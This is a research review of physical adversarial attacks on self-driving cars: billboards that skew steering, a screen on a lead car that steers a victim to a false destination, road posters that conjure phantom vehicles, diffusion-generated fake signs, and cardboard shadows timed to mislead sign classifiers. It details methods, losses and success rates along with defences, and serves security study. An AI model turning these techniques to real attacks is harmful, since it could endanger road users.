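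With the PhysGAN sign, the car moved 1.5 metres off its path and reached the kerb after 10 seconds. It moved 1.09 metres with RP2 and 0.29 metres with random noise, and didn't reach the kerb in either case. It also moved 0.47 metres with the original sign, so about half a metre of deviation may just reflect the imprecision of the method. The test also held each error for a full second, or 2.2 metres of road, whereas a car at 20 mph with a camera that takes 20 frames a second receives a new steering angle every 0.45 metres.

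How dangerous an error of a given size is depends on what the degrees refer to. Udacity's driving data, which Kong and colleagues used in their digital tests, record the angle of the steering wheel. On an ordinary car the steering wheel turns roughly 15 times as far as the front wheels, so an error of 7.2° would turn the front wheels by only about half a degree. For small angles, a car that holds its front wheels at an angle δ over a distance x moves sideways by about

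y = x² · tan δ / (2 · wheelbase)

In 10 seconds at 5 mph, a car covers 22 metres. If its wheelbase is 2.7 metres, turning the front wheels by half a degree takes it about 0.8 metres off its path, and turning them by 7.2° takes it more than 10 metres off. The 1.5 metres in the hand-steered test is much closer to the first figure. The paper doesn't specify which angle it means, but the result suggests a slow drift rather than a sudden swerve.

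### What the attacker had to know

PhysGAN is a white-box attack. Its encoder is part of the steering model, and training its generator requires the model's parameters. For the road test, Kong and colleagues also trained the steering model, Dave-2, themselves, using videos of drives towards the same board. The attacker therefore knew both the network and the stretch of road shown in its training videos.

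The three steering models are small research networks that use little input besides the camera image. Kong and colleagues also changed them to process 20 frames at once instead of one. The results are weak evidence of how a commercial system would behave, since it may have other sensors, a map and limits on how fast the steering can change.

It is also uncertain whether people would notice the signs. Kong and colleagues call them visually indistinguishable from the originals and show the two side by side, but describe no test with observers. *UniAda* (2026), which presents a rival attack, objects that people can easily spot the replaced billboards in PhysGAN and DeepBillboard, and that both methods work only where there is a billboard. GANs can also produce road-surface posters, such as those in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), which make a car detect obstacles that are not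 there.

### What happens when the car really turns

No independent group appears to have repeated the PhysGAN road test. The closest thing to a replication concerns DeepBillboard, an earlier attack from the same university. DeepBillboard directly optimises the billboard's colours over all frames of several recorded drives towards it, without using a GAN or imitating an existing advertisement.

Zhou and colleagues tested printed advertisements on a six-by-four-foot board, from 100 feet away and at 20 mph. For each of three lighting conditions, they made one design to steer the car left and one to steer it right. Average steering errors ranged from 4.9° to 15.5° in sunny and cloudy weather. At dusk, the leftward design reached 26.4° and the rightward one 8.5°. The researchers had expected larger errors based on their digital versions, including 42.3° for the leftward design at dusk.

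Zhou and colleagues counted a frame as dangerous if the error exceeded 19.8°, because that would take a car at 20 mph one metre off course in a third of a second. By this standard, 268 of 900 frames were dangerous. None of the 20 frames that Kong and colleagues list for each sign would count as dangerous. But the calculation assumes that the car immediately moves in the direction of the steering angle. A car turns more gradually, and if the degrees refer to the steering wheel, the formula above gives a sideways movement of about 4 centimetres. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real test would need an autonomous vehicle, which they didn't have.

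von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, put DeepBillboard into a driving simulator in which the network's output moved the car. They had to rebuild the method because the published code did not run. On a straight road, billboards designed to steer the car off to the left succeeded in 3 of 1,500 runs. Billboards designed to steer it right succeeded in about 99%.

The researchers attribute the difference to the steering network, a version of Dave-2 that they had trained on a track with five right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. The network had apparently learned to turn right too readily. A high success rate can therefore depend on a weakness in one network, and an attacker who doesn't know the training data could not predict which direction would work.

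The many failures to the left have a more general cause. Researchers design the billboard from videos of a car that stays in its lane. Once the attack starts to work, the car leaves that path and its camera films the board from positions that were not in the videos. The better the attack works, the less the design fits what the camera records, and the network can steer back to the middle. This never happens when a person drives past in a straight line, as in both road tests. Von Stein and colleagues call such a drive an ideal case for DeepBillboard that is unlikely in practice.

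Von Stein and colleagues' own method, DeepManeuver, updates the billboard as the simulated car moves, so the final design accounts for the car's changed path. It raised the success rate by an average of 20.7 percentage points across six combinations of road and direction. On the straight road, leftward attacks now succeeded in 21 to 30% of runs, depending on how finely the billboard was divided. Most of these attacks still failed, even though they were designed with full knowledge of a simple network. The researchers expect all the methods to do worse against a better network.

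Zhou and colleagues had already found that the least affected of their four models was the one trained on pictures cropped to the road surface. In one scene, its average error was only 0.44°. They think the cropping helped because a network that relies on the road is less likely to react to a billboard.

### Newer driving models

More recent end-to-end systems usually predict waypoints, a series of positions that the car should pass through in the next few seconds, instead of a steering angle. A controller, which is ordinary software and not a neural network, turns the waypoints into steering and acceleration.

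Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, used printed-style patterns to attack three complete systems from a public competition in the driving simulator CARLA. They knew the neural networks' parameters but left the systems unchanged. Patterns intended to stop the car often worked on several systems, but changing its steering was harder. Two of the systems, NEAT and TCP, compare the network's waypoints with the next GPS point on the route. If the two directions differ too much, the system ignores the waypoints and steers towards the GPS point. A billboard can therefore fail to steer the car off course even when it misleads the network as the attacker intended.

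Some experimental systems include a language model and can describe the scene or recommend an action in words. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed a two-metre-wide pattern on a simulated billboard beside a motorway. The pattern was designed to make three such systems recommend a right turn into a concrete barrier at 85 km/h, and they did so in 76 to 82% of frames. Without the attack, they recommended inappropriate actions in 4 to 6% of frames, averaged over this scenario and one other. Recommending a turn does not necessarily make the car turn. The attack was black-box, but designing each pattern took about 6,000 queries, which an attacker could hardly make to someone else's car.

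*Off the Rails* (2026) tested a single pattern on planners that generate paths much as image generators produce images. On recorded drives, the share of cases in which the planner DiffusionDrive came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. Current models are still sensitive to patterns in the scene, but these results come from simulation or recorded data, and none shows a full-size car leaving its lane.

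### Steering along a chosen path

Pushing a car off course is easier than making it go somewhere in particular. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, point out that attacks like PhysGAN only maximise how far the car deviates, so the attacker cannot be sure of causing an accident. They showed that a fixed pattern can lead a car to a chosen spot, but only in a simple racing game seen from above, where the attacker had full knowledge of the network driving the car.

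A fixed billboard can also steer a car off course in a more realistic simulator. In almost every run, von Stein and colleagues made the car follow its lane and then turn into the billboard. The car changed lanes as intended in just over half of the runs when it had to pass within one metre of each target point, and in more than 85% when the limit was two metres. It cut a corner as intended in 68% of runs. The researchers again attacked their own network, and they designed each billboard for one manoeuvre at one place.

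In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) simulated an electronic billboard that tracks an approaching car with a camera and changes its picture to suit the car's position. They used it to move a car from a straight course onto the wrong side of the road, which they could not do with a still image. In another scenario, a still image was enough to make the car go straight on instead of turning right. This was probably easier because the car drove towards the board and kept it in view.

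All these attacks end when the car passes the billboard. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by putting the screen on the back of another car, which drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. The goal is to bring the victim to a destination of the attacker's choice without a crash, while it still drives smoothly and obeys the traffic rules.

The screen shows one of five patterns, each designed to produce a particular amount of steering to the left or right, or none. To make the patterns robust, Sun and colleagues solve

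min over δ, max over c, of L(δ, c)

where δ is the pattern, c stands for limited changes to the surroundings and the other sensor signals, and L is the difference between the path that the victim plans and the one the attacker wants. Expectation over transformation looks for the pattern with the best average result, but this method looks for one that still works under the worst changes it can find. During the drive, a camera on the attacker's car watches the victim. If the victim doesn't turn far enough, the screen switches to a stronger pattern. This feedback is what a printed advertisement lacks.

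Sun and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA on two driving systems, TCP and SimLingo, which includes a language model. They knew the parameters of both systems, but not the victim car's planned route or its outputs during the drive. They counted an attack as successful if the car came within six metres of the false destination.

| Junctions on the false route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
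| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

The success rate per route was therefore 87% for both systems and fell as the number of junctions grew. Sun and colleagues blame most failures on simulator crashes, badly timed traffic lights and narrow roads. They do not discuss the GPS rule that Wong and colleagues found in TCP, and they may have used a different version of TCP.

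It is harder to tell how much of this success is due to the patterns. A driving system might tend to follow the car in front anyway, and the simulated results include no comparison with a blank screen. The best evidence that the patterns have an effect is that the victim's steering changed in the intended direction after 73% of pattern changes with SimLingo and 78% with TCP. If the patterns had no effect, one would expect about half.

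On one route, the attack worked in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. It failed twice in heavy rain, which blurred the pattern, and once at sunset, when a reflection changed the screen's colours. Patterns made for one version of TCP also led two other versions along the whole false route in six of eight tests. These versions are closely related, as they would be after a software update, so the result does not show that the patterns would work on an unknown system. Smoothing out high-contrast areas in the camera image reduced the number of successes from 13 to 9 out of 14, but in the four additional failures the car still covered at least 98% of the false route.

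The attacked car drove about as smoothly as on a normal trip along the same route, but it failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. A passenger who knows the city or looks at a map could also notice the wrong route.

Sun and colleagues also ran a much smaller physical test indoors with two model cars, using a phone as the screen and running TCP on a separate computer. The victim car only had to go straight. In one room, the left pattern produced an average steering angle of 20.5° to the left and the right pattern 13.1° to the right, compared with 1.4° when there was no pattern. In the other room, the right pattern produced 10.0°. The runs show that a real camera can pick up the patterns, but they lasted less than 20 seconds and had no junctions, so they don't show that an attacker could lead a real car across a city.

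## Can generated patterns that look ordinary make a car see objects that are not there?

PhysGAN used a GAN to hide a steering attack in an advertisement. The same kind of network can produce a poster that looks like asphalt and makes a 3D detector report a vehicle on an empty road. Newer text-to-image generators can make pictures of a ghost or a panda that a car detects as a traffic sign. The poster and the pictures are both creation attacks, and neither requires the attacker to touch a real sign or another car.

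### A poster disguised as asphalt

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Creating Attack Against Vision-Based BEV Space 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) optimised the colours of a single poster until 3D detectors reported an object where the poster lay on the road. It worked across many scenes, viewpoints and distances, but they said it looked like meaningless graffiti, so a driver could easily notice it. Because there was only one design, a carmaker could also train a detector to ignore it.

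The same group tried to solve both problems with AdvRoad, which it presented in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* at the AAAI conference in 2026. AdvRoad produces many different posters, each 2 by 4 metres, about the size of a car.

The researchers first photographed roads with a drone and cut out more than 2,000 pieces of road surface. These served as the real pictures for a GAN, whose generator makes a poster G(n) from a list of random numbers, n. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

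L_G = L_cls + λ · L_obj

L_cls is low when the discriminator classifies the poster as real road, and L_obj is low when a 3D detector detects a vehicle on it. The researchers set λ to 0.1.

For L_obj, AdvRoad reuses the detector's own training loss. A detector normally learns from pictures in which people have marked the correct boxes, and the loss measures how far its output is from those boxes. AdvRoad blanks out the real objects in the picture, because their share of the loss would otherwise outweigh the poster's. It also removes their boxes and adds a false one for a vehicle at the poster's position, so the loss now measures how far the detector is from reporting that vehicle. As in PhysGAN, training changes the generator and not the attacked network.

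The program must also insert the poster into each photograph as a camera would record it. It picks a place on the road and projects the poster's four corners into the photograph. For each pixel between the corners, it finds the point on the road that the pixel shows. A pixel gives only a direction, so the program uses the road's approximate height to identify the one point in that direction at that height. It then gives the pixel the poster's colour at that point.

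This geometry limits the attack's range. On a flat road, a camera at height h records a point at distance D

v = f · h / D

pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose h is 1.5 metres and f is 1,000 pixels. A poster that lies between 7 and 11 metres ahead then covers 78 rows of the picture, but between 20 and 24 metres it covers only about 12. An upright sign would shrink much less over the same distance.

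Finally, AdvRoad fits a poster to a particular scene. The generator now stays fixed too, and the program changes only its input:

n_new = n − α · ∇J

J is the detector's loss with the false answer, ∇J measures how J changes with each number in n, and α is the step size. The program takes 30 such steps and keeps n close to its starting point so that the poster still looks like a road.

### How often a false vehicle appeared

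The researchers inserted posters at two places in each of 1,000 pictures from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, 7 to 10 metres from the car. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The six detectors pair each of three designs with each of two image-processing networks, ResNet50 and Swin. The table gives the share of the 2,000 attempts that succeeded. For comparison, it also gives results for photographs of real vehicles, laid flat on the road.

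| Detector | Photograph of a vehicle | AdvRoad | AdvRoad, within 0.5 m | Earlier poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 30.4% | 62.6% | 23.3% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 25.7% | 60.2% | 28.8% | 91.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 45.1% | 49.1% | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 23.4% | 39.1% | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 6.3% | 44.5% | 8.2% | 82.6% |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 20.9% | 37.3% | 8.9% | 83.9% |

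Without a poster, the detectors found some other object within the 2-metre limit in at most 1.5% of attempts. Posters of random noise succeeded in at most 8%. AdvRoad therefore has a real effect, although on one detector it did only slightly better than a photograph of a car. The researchers counted any detection with confidence above 10%, and a car's software might ignore the weaker ones.

The AdvRoad figures also depend on the attacker tuning the poster to the same picture in which it is tested. Without this tuning, the generated posters' success rate on BEVDet with ResNet50 fell from 62.6% to 23.4%. The earlier poster reached 91.0% on the same detector with one design for all scenes. An attacker who can't model the scene in advance would therefore lose much more by choosing AdvRoad over the earlier poster than the table suggests, though picking the best of many generated posters would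 recover some of the loss.

The short range leaves little time for the attack to work. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, a car goes from 10 to 7 metres from the poster in four or five frames, barely enough for Apollo to start tracking the false vehicle. The car also couldn't stop within 10 metres, so it would run over the poster while braking. The main danger would be that a car behind hits it.

### Printed posters and unfamiliar detectors

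For the physical test, the researchers trained a new detector for their own camera, because 3D detectors depend on the camera's geometry. They then printed a poster on banner fabric.

| Condition | Attempts in which the detector reported a false vehicle |
|---|---|
| Sunlight | 49.4% (170 of 344) |
| Partly covered poster | 43.8% (92 of 210) |
| Wrinkled poster | 40.2% (103 of 256) |
| Shade | 28.3% (78 of 276) |
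| Indoors | 19.5% (57 of 292) |

Wrinkling or partly covering the poster usually moved the false vehicle but did not remove it. Colour changes caused by lighting, printing or reflections weakened the attack more. AdvRoad is more sensitive to these changes than the earlier poster because it depends on small differences between similar shades rather than on vivid colours. The researchers did not test at night or in rain, and they expect both posters to work poorly in those conditions.

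The attack also works poorly on detectors other than the one it was designed for. The search requires the target detector's parameters, so for this test the researchers generated 500 posters for one detector, kept the ten best and tried them on the others. The success rate was 25.5% between two closely related detectors that shared the Swin network, and 10.5% when the second used ResNet50. Some posters made for BEVFormer succeeded in only 2.4% of attempts on BEVDet, hardly more than with no poster. These figures are more relevant to a car on sale than the 62.6%, because the attacker does not know which detector the car uses.

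AdvRoad resists defences better than the earlier poster. After the researchers briefly trained the detectors on pictures that contained the posters, the earlier poster succeeded in less than 2% of attempts and AdvRoad in about 20%. When they trained a separate network to find posters and blank them out, the earlier poster succeeded in 19.7% of attempts and AdvRoad in 32.4%. To stop AdvRoad, a defender has to recognise many designs that look like road, rather than one conspicuous picture.

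### Signs made from a text description

Diffusion models generally produce better pictures than GANs. They learn by removing noise added to real pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step, and a text description can guide the result.

Sato, Yue and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2024) that pictures from diffusion models can fool detectors without any optimisation. They asked for stop signs with something wrong, such as being blue, being square or saying "hello". When the diffusion model DeepFloyd IF changed only the wording, five detectors still reported a stop sign in 88% of pictures on average. When it changed the shape, colour, wording and pattern together, the average fell to 32%. The corresponding figure for an older, GAN-based generator was 7.5%.

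The researchers suspect that diffusion models add stop-sign features that detectors use but people do not notice. To test this, they trained a classifier to rely less on such features. It labelled 61% of the fully altered signs as stop signs, compared with 78% for an ordinary classifier.

They also showed 11 printed pictures to the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, and its display showed a stop sign for eight of them. They had chosen the 11 pictures for their high scores on other detectors. The effect was less reliable at other distances, and they did not consider it an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

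Whether a picture fools a detector also depends on its surroundings. *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) placed the same kind of pictures in street photographs, and a detector generally recognised fewer of them as stop signs than against a black background. It detected one picture with 80% confidence in one street and missed it in another. The paper's own system uses three language-model agents: one writes the description for the image generator, another chooses where to put the picture in the scene, and the third checks the result and requests changes. The location also affects whether people find the picture plausible, since an odd design looks normal on an advertising board but not on the front of a house.

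### Adding optimisation to a diffusion model

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made such pictures far more effective. Their method, DiffSign, uses the generator Stable Diffusion and white-box access to the detector YOLOv5. It doesn't change the pixels of a finished picture. Instead, it adjusts the noise from which the picture develops, along with another input that guides the generator, to minimise

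L = L_s + λ · L_d

L_d = average of [max(0, T − c)]²

Here c is the score the detector gives the intended sign in each of the boxes that best match the picture's position, and T is the score at which the detector reports a sign. If T is 0.5, a box with a score of 0.2 adds 0.09 to the average, and one with a score of 0.6 adds nothing.

L_s keeps the picture looking like its disguise, such as a painted ghost. It uses CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to measure how poorly the picture matches a description of the disguise that leaves out the sign. Without L_s, the attack worked about as often, but the word "STOP" tended to appear in the picture.

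Stable Diffusion contains little information about Chinese speed-limit signs, so an attack involving them started from a picture of a real sign. This raised the success rate in simulation from 14.6% to 82.5%.

Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, with a camera set up like Apollo's. These are the shares of video frames in which YOLOv5 reported the intended sign:

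| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

DiffSign also transferred to other detectors much better than AdvRoad did. On a sunny day, six other detectors reported the false stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames. In simulation, an older attack that changes individual pixels reached 98.6% on the detector it was designed for, but no more than about 20% on any of seven others. Ma and colleagues say they do not know why DiffSign transfers so well. Its success also varied between settings for one detector, DETR, which reported the sign in 99% of frames outdoors but in only 42% of the simulated pictures.

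The researchers then drove two production cars from unnamed leading brands past the posters. The attack used no knowledge of the cars' software. They made ten runs for each scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either ahead of the car or to one side. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure the sign had been cleared from its memory. A false speed limit or "children crossing" sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. This is strong evidence that a car on sale can misread such a picture, but the researchers recorded only what the display showed, not whether the car would brake.

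In a driving simulator, where the software did control the car, the false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier kinds of picture never did. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detector recognising the older designs only when the car was too close to react.

### False road edges

Some cars also map the lanes and road edges from their camera images as they drive. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to look for ordinary-looking changes to a scene that cause errors in this map. Their program, MIRAGE, keeps the road layout of a real driving scene fixed and searches for shadows, wet patches or surface textures that mislead the mapping network. It needs white-box access to that network.

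In edited images, MIRAGE suppressed 57.7% of the road edges that the network had detected. When used to create false edges, it added an average of 1.88 per scene, and a simple route planner stopped unnecessarily in 33% of cases. As a proof of concept, the researchers also copied the rough outlines of some patterns onto a closed road in chalk, and the map changed in the intended direction.

### Would a driver notice?

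Making a pattern look ordinary can weaken it considerably. Training AdvRoad's generator without the discriminator raised its success rates from between 37% and 63% to between 70% and 87%, but the posters no longer resembled road, and those made for the same detector all looked much alike. Requiring DiffSign's patterns to imitate a picture of the attacker's choice lowered the success rate for stop signs from 82.2% to 66.9% in simulation.

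The trade-off is less severe for signs because people and detectors rely on different features. Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from their false stop signs. Without the usual text, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector still did 82% of the time. Without the usual shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. An attacker can therefore remove the word, which matters most to people, with little effect on the detector. A road poster probably has no similar feature to remove, since it has to imitate a fairly uniform grey surface.

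An ordinary appearance can also hide a pattern from software that looks for suspicious patches. Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign against three such defences. It still succeeded in 44% of cases against the most effective one, which also reduced the detection of genuine signs to 4%.

It is less certain how ordinary the patterns look to people. AdvRoad's evidence is LPIPS, a score from a neural network that compares the picture with and without the poster, where lower means more similar. On BEVDet with ResNet50, AdvRoad's poster scored 0.147 and the earlier poster 0.193. But the score barely separated a photograph of a car (0.207) from random noise (0.214), which a driver would hardly confuse. The score also depends on how much of the picture changes, since shrinking the AdvRoad poster to 1.5 by 3 metres lowered it to 0.112. The researchers did not ask anyone whether they noticed the posters.

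Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, compared such scores with human judgement. They asked 126 people to rate how natural 2,688 simulated pictures of cars looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the cars had adversarial patterns. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. The correlation between LPIPS and the ratings was 0.11, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pictures in the same order. For SSIM, another common similarity score, it was 0.46. On real photographs, the correlation for LPIPS was negative, at −0.27. Li and colleagues advise against using either score for physical attacks. They studied patterns on cars, not on roads, but their results give little reason to trust LPIPS as a measure of what a driver would notice.

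Surveys are better evidence, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. Sato and colleagues describe their altered stop signs as stealthy to 93% of people, because only 7% said that a picture with the wrong wording contained a stop sign. But only 65% said so of photographs of real stop signs. People can also decide that a picture doesn't contain a stop sign and still find it very odd. Ma and colleagues therefore also asked 121 people whether they thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. For DiffSign, 41% said yes, still a minority but more than the 12% to 18% for earlier attacks without the word "STOP". The survey gives no figure for an ordinary advertisement for comparison.

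MIRAGE used two image-interpreting AI models instead of people to rate realism. The models judged 80% to 84% of its pictures realistic, compared with at least 96% of unaltered ones. They rated the generated pictures, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the chalk drawings looked on the road.

A more relevant test is whether people react to the patterns while watching a drive. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) reports such a test, in which participants watched simulated drives with and without patterns of light projected onto the road. The share who missed the patterns was similar to the share who raised no alert during normal drives. The studies of AdvRoad and DiffSign included no comparable test. Even a driver who notices an odd patch of asphalt has no reason to expect the car to brake for it.

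## Can a shadow make a car misread a traffic sign?

An attacker can cast a shadow on a sign without printing a pattern or touching the sign, and drivers often see shaded signs on sunny days. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for triangular shadows that make a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another. This is a black-box alteration attack, but the attacker has to see the classifier's confidence in each possible answer.

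### A triangle of shade

The researchers first needed a simple model of what a shadow does to a picture. They used the LAB colour system, which describes each pixel by its lightness (L) and by two colour values, one running from green to red (A) and one from blue to yellow (B). In 400 photographs, the lightness of shaded areas averaged 43% of that of unshaded areas, while the A value averaged 99% and the B value 90%. Zhong and colleagues therefore changed only the lightness, and only inside the triangle:

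L_new = k · L

With k = 0.43, a lightness of 80 becomes about 34. A lower k gives a darker shadow. In real photographs, k varies widely because it depends on the light, the surface and the camera.

A triangle can be described by six numbers, two for each corner. More complicated shapes work better. Shadows with nine edges raised the attack's success rate on German signs from 90.80% to 97.59%, but they look less natural and are harder to produce.

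### Why gradients fail, and how a swarm searches instead

An attacker who doesn't know a classifier's parameters can often estimate a gradient by changing the picture slightly and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. Zhong and colleagues tried this with the corners of the triangular shadow, but the estimates were either close to zero or enormous, probably because each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. Suppose the attacker moves a corner by a hundredth of a pixel. Usually no pixel changes sides, so the estimated slope is zero. If one pixel does change sides and the confidence drops by 0.05, the estimate is a drop of 5 per pixel of movement, although confidence can't fall by more than 1.

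The researchers turned to particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by the way flocks of birds search for food. Each "particle" is one candidate triangle, with a position x (its six coordinates) and a speed v. The program draws all the triangles on the picture and asks the classifier how confident it still is in the correct sign. Each particle remembers the best triangle it has tried so far, p, and the whole swarm shares the best one that any particle has found, g. In the usual form of the method, every particle then moves according to

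v_new = w · v + a · (p − x) + b · (g − x)

x_new = x + v_new

where w determines how strongly the particle keeps its course, and a and b are partly random weights. Take a single coordinate with x = 10, v = 2, p = 12 and g = 20, and set all three weights to one half. The new speed is 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, so the coordinate moves to 17, most of the way towards the swarm's best value. The method only compares confidence scores and never needs a slope.

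The search ends as soon as the classifier misclassifies the sign. If the search gets stuck, the program starts again with new random triangles, for up to five runs. Allowing 100 runs raised the success rate on German signs only to 93.22%.

For real signs, the researchers added expectation over transformation, which here means averaging the confidence over the original picture and ten variants with different viewpoints, resolutions, brightness, blur and values of k. They also wanted the classifier to make the same mistake in every frame, because a car that takes a majority vote across frames might discard inconsistent errors. So the program first looks for a triangle that causes any wrong answer, then searches again for one that makes the classifier as confident as possible in that answer. The attacker still can't choose which wrong sign the classifier will output.

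### Success rates on image files

Zhong and colleagues attacked two classifiers common in this research. LISA-CNN recognises 16 types of American sign, and GTSRB-CNN recognises 43 types of German sign. The table shows the share of test pictures that the classifiers misread in any way, and the average number of pictures the attacker had to submit before an attack succeeded.

| Shadow | American signs misread | German signs misread | Queries, American | Queries, German |
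|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark, k = 0.20 | 100% | 97.37% | 27 | 98 |
| Average, k = 0.43 | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91 | 127 |
| Lighter, k = 0.55 | 93.18% | 84.25% | 169 | 188 |
| Faint, k = 0.70 | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293 | 343 |

Even faint shadows often worked. But the researchers had removed all pictures in which the sign was already dark or in shade (average lightness below 120, apparently on a scale up to 255), so the rates apply to well-lit signs. On an overcast day, or where several lamps light the sign from different sides, an attacker may not be able to cast a clear shadow.

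### Shadows on real signs

For the outdoor test, the researchers used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on an American 25 mph sign and filmed the sign while moving the camera closer. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames and read it as 35 mph in 95.91% of them. A majority vote over the frames would therefore have given the wrong limit.

They also tested four signs in a dark stairwell, with a flashlight in place of the sun. They walked up the stairs towards each sign and recorded 100 frames.

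| Real sign | Most common wrong answer | Frames misread | Frames with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 35 mph | 100% | 88% |
| 30 mph | 35 mph | 100% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 30 mph | 95% | 71% |
| 45 mph | Signal ahead | 100% | 76% |

In three of the four cases, the most common answer differed from the real limit by a single digit. The attacker can't choose the error, so the result may be harmless, as when the 35 mph sign was read as 30 mph. The stairwell is a poor model of a road at night, because headlights would make the shadow fainter.

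Both tests are at the "moving camera" step on the scale from stationary pictures to real driving. Nobody drove a car, and the outdoor result comes from one video of one sign. The researchers marked the sign's position by hand in every outdoor frame before passing the sign's image to the classifier. The 2018 stop-sign stickers became less effective when the cropping varied, and a shadow might too.

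The object that casts the shadow is also easier to notice than the shadow itself. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so the shadow's edge blurs more as the object moves away from the sign. The blur is about 9 millimetres wide when the object is one metre from the sign and about 9 centimetres wide at ten metres, which would smear a small triangle on a sign 60 centimetres across. A sharp shadow therefore requires an object close to the sign, where passers-by can see it.

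### A shadow that works at a set time

A fixed piece of cardboard casts a shadow that moves across the sign during the day. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this movement to time the attack, so that the shadow causes an error only at rush hour, for example.

Researchers simulated the attack on eight German speed-limit signs that faced south at a latitude of 45 degrees. They placed the cardboard one metre in front of each sign and timed the attack for 8:30 in the morning. The program calculated the sun's position and the shadow for every second from 8:25 to 8:35. All eight attacks worked at the intended time and lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one example, the classifier read a 30 km/h sign correctly until 8:28:07. It then read the sign as 80 km/h for two minutes and as 20 km/h for another 45 seconds, before reading it correctly again.

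The researchers expect the attack to work again at the same time on later days if the weather is similar. But the shadow could miss its target within a few days unless someone adjusts the cardboard. The sun moves 15 degrees an hour, so it moved only about 0.7 degrees while the attack in the example lasted. Around the equinoxes, its height at a given time of day changes by up to 0.4 degrees from one day to the next.

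### Better classifiers and longer approaches

The two classifiers are relatively easy to fool. Both take in pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, and LISA-CNN has 0.74 million parameters. GTSRB-CNN has 16.6 million, more than the common general-purpose network ResNet-18, but its design is simple. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) found both classifiers considerably easier to fool than general-purpose networks. Their tests used printed patterns designed with full knowledge of each network, so the comparison does not cover shadows directly.

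Shadows designed to fool one network can also fool stronger ones, though less often. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) created shadows to fool GTSRB-CNN, then tested four general-purpose networks on the same images. These networks correctly classified 96 to 99% of the unaltered German signs but only 57 to 71% of the shadowed ones. This transfer matters because a car doesn't show an attacker the confidence scores that the original search requires.

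A network's design also affects how well it resists shadows. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, tested several classifiers against simulated shadows, patches of light and obstructions. The most resistant networks had a spatial transformer, a component that learns to straighten and zoom in on the relevant part of a picture.

A car's camera also captures a sign many times as the car approaches. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, searched for one shadow that would work in all 30 frames of a sequence showing the approach to a German sign. Their search favored shadows that misled the classifier and also changed which parts of the sign a second network weighted most heavily. A triangular shadow caused errors in at least 17 of the 30 frames in 84.2% of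 the sequences, and in at least 29 frames in 52.3%. Without the second network, the share of sequences with errors in at least 29 frames was 40.4%.

This test was entirely digital, and it handled distance in a questionable way. The program enlarged every frame until the sign filled it, then made the shadow grow from one frame to the next, for example from 60% to 100% of its full size. A real shadow covers the same part of the sign however far away the car is, so the rates don't show how well a stationary shadow would work.

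None of these experiments required a detector to find the shadowed sign in a street scene. *Invisible but Detected*, by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, describes an attack on object detectors called Shadow Hack, but that attack manipulates the empty areas behind objects in lidar data, not shadows in a camera image.

### Training a classifier to ignore shadows

Full adversarial training would take too long because it would mean running the swarm search on every training picture, so Zhong and colleagues added a random shadow to each picture instead. They then attacked the retrained classifiers with average shadows.

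| | American signs, before | American signs, after | German signs, before | German signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that failed | 1.73% | 40.93% | 9.53% | 25.57% |
| Queries per successful attack | 91 | 850 | 127 | 465 |
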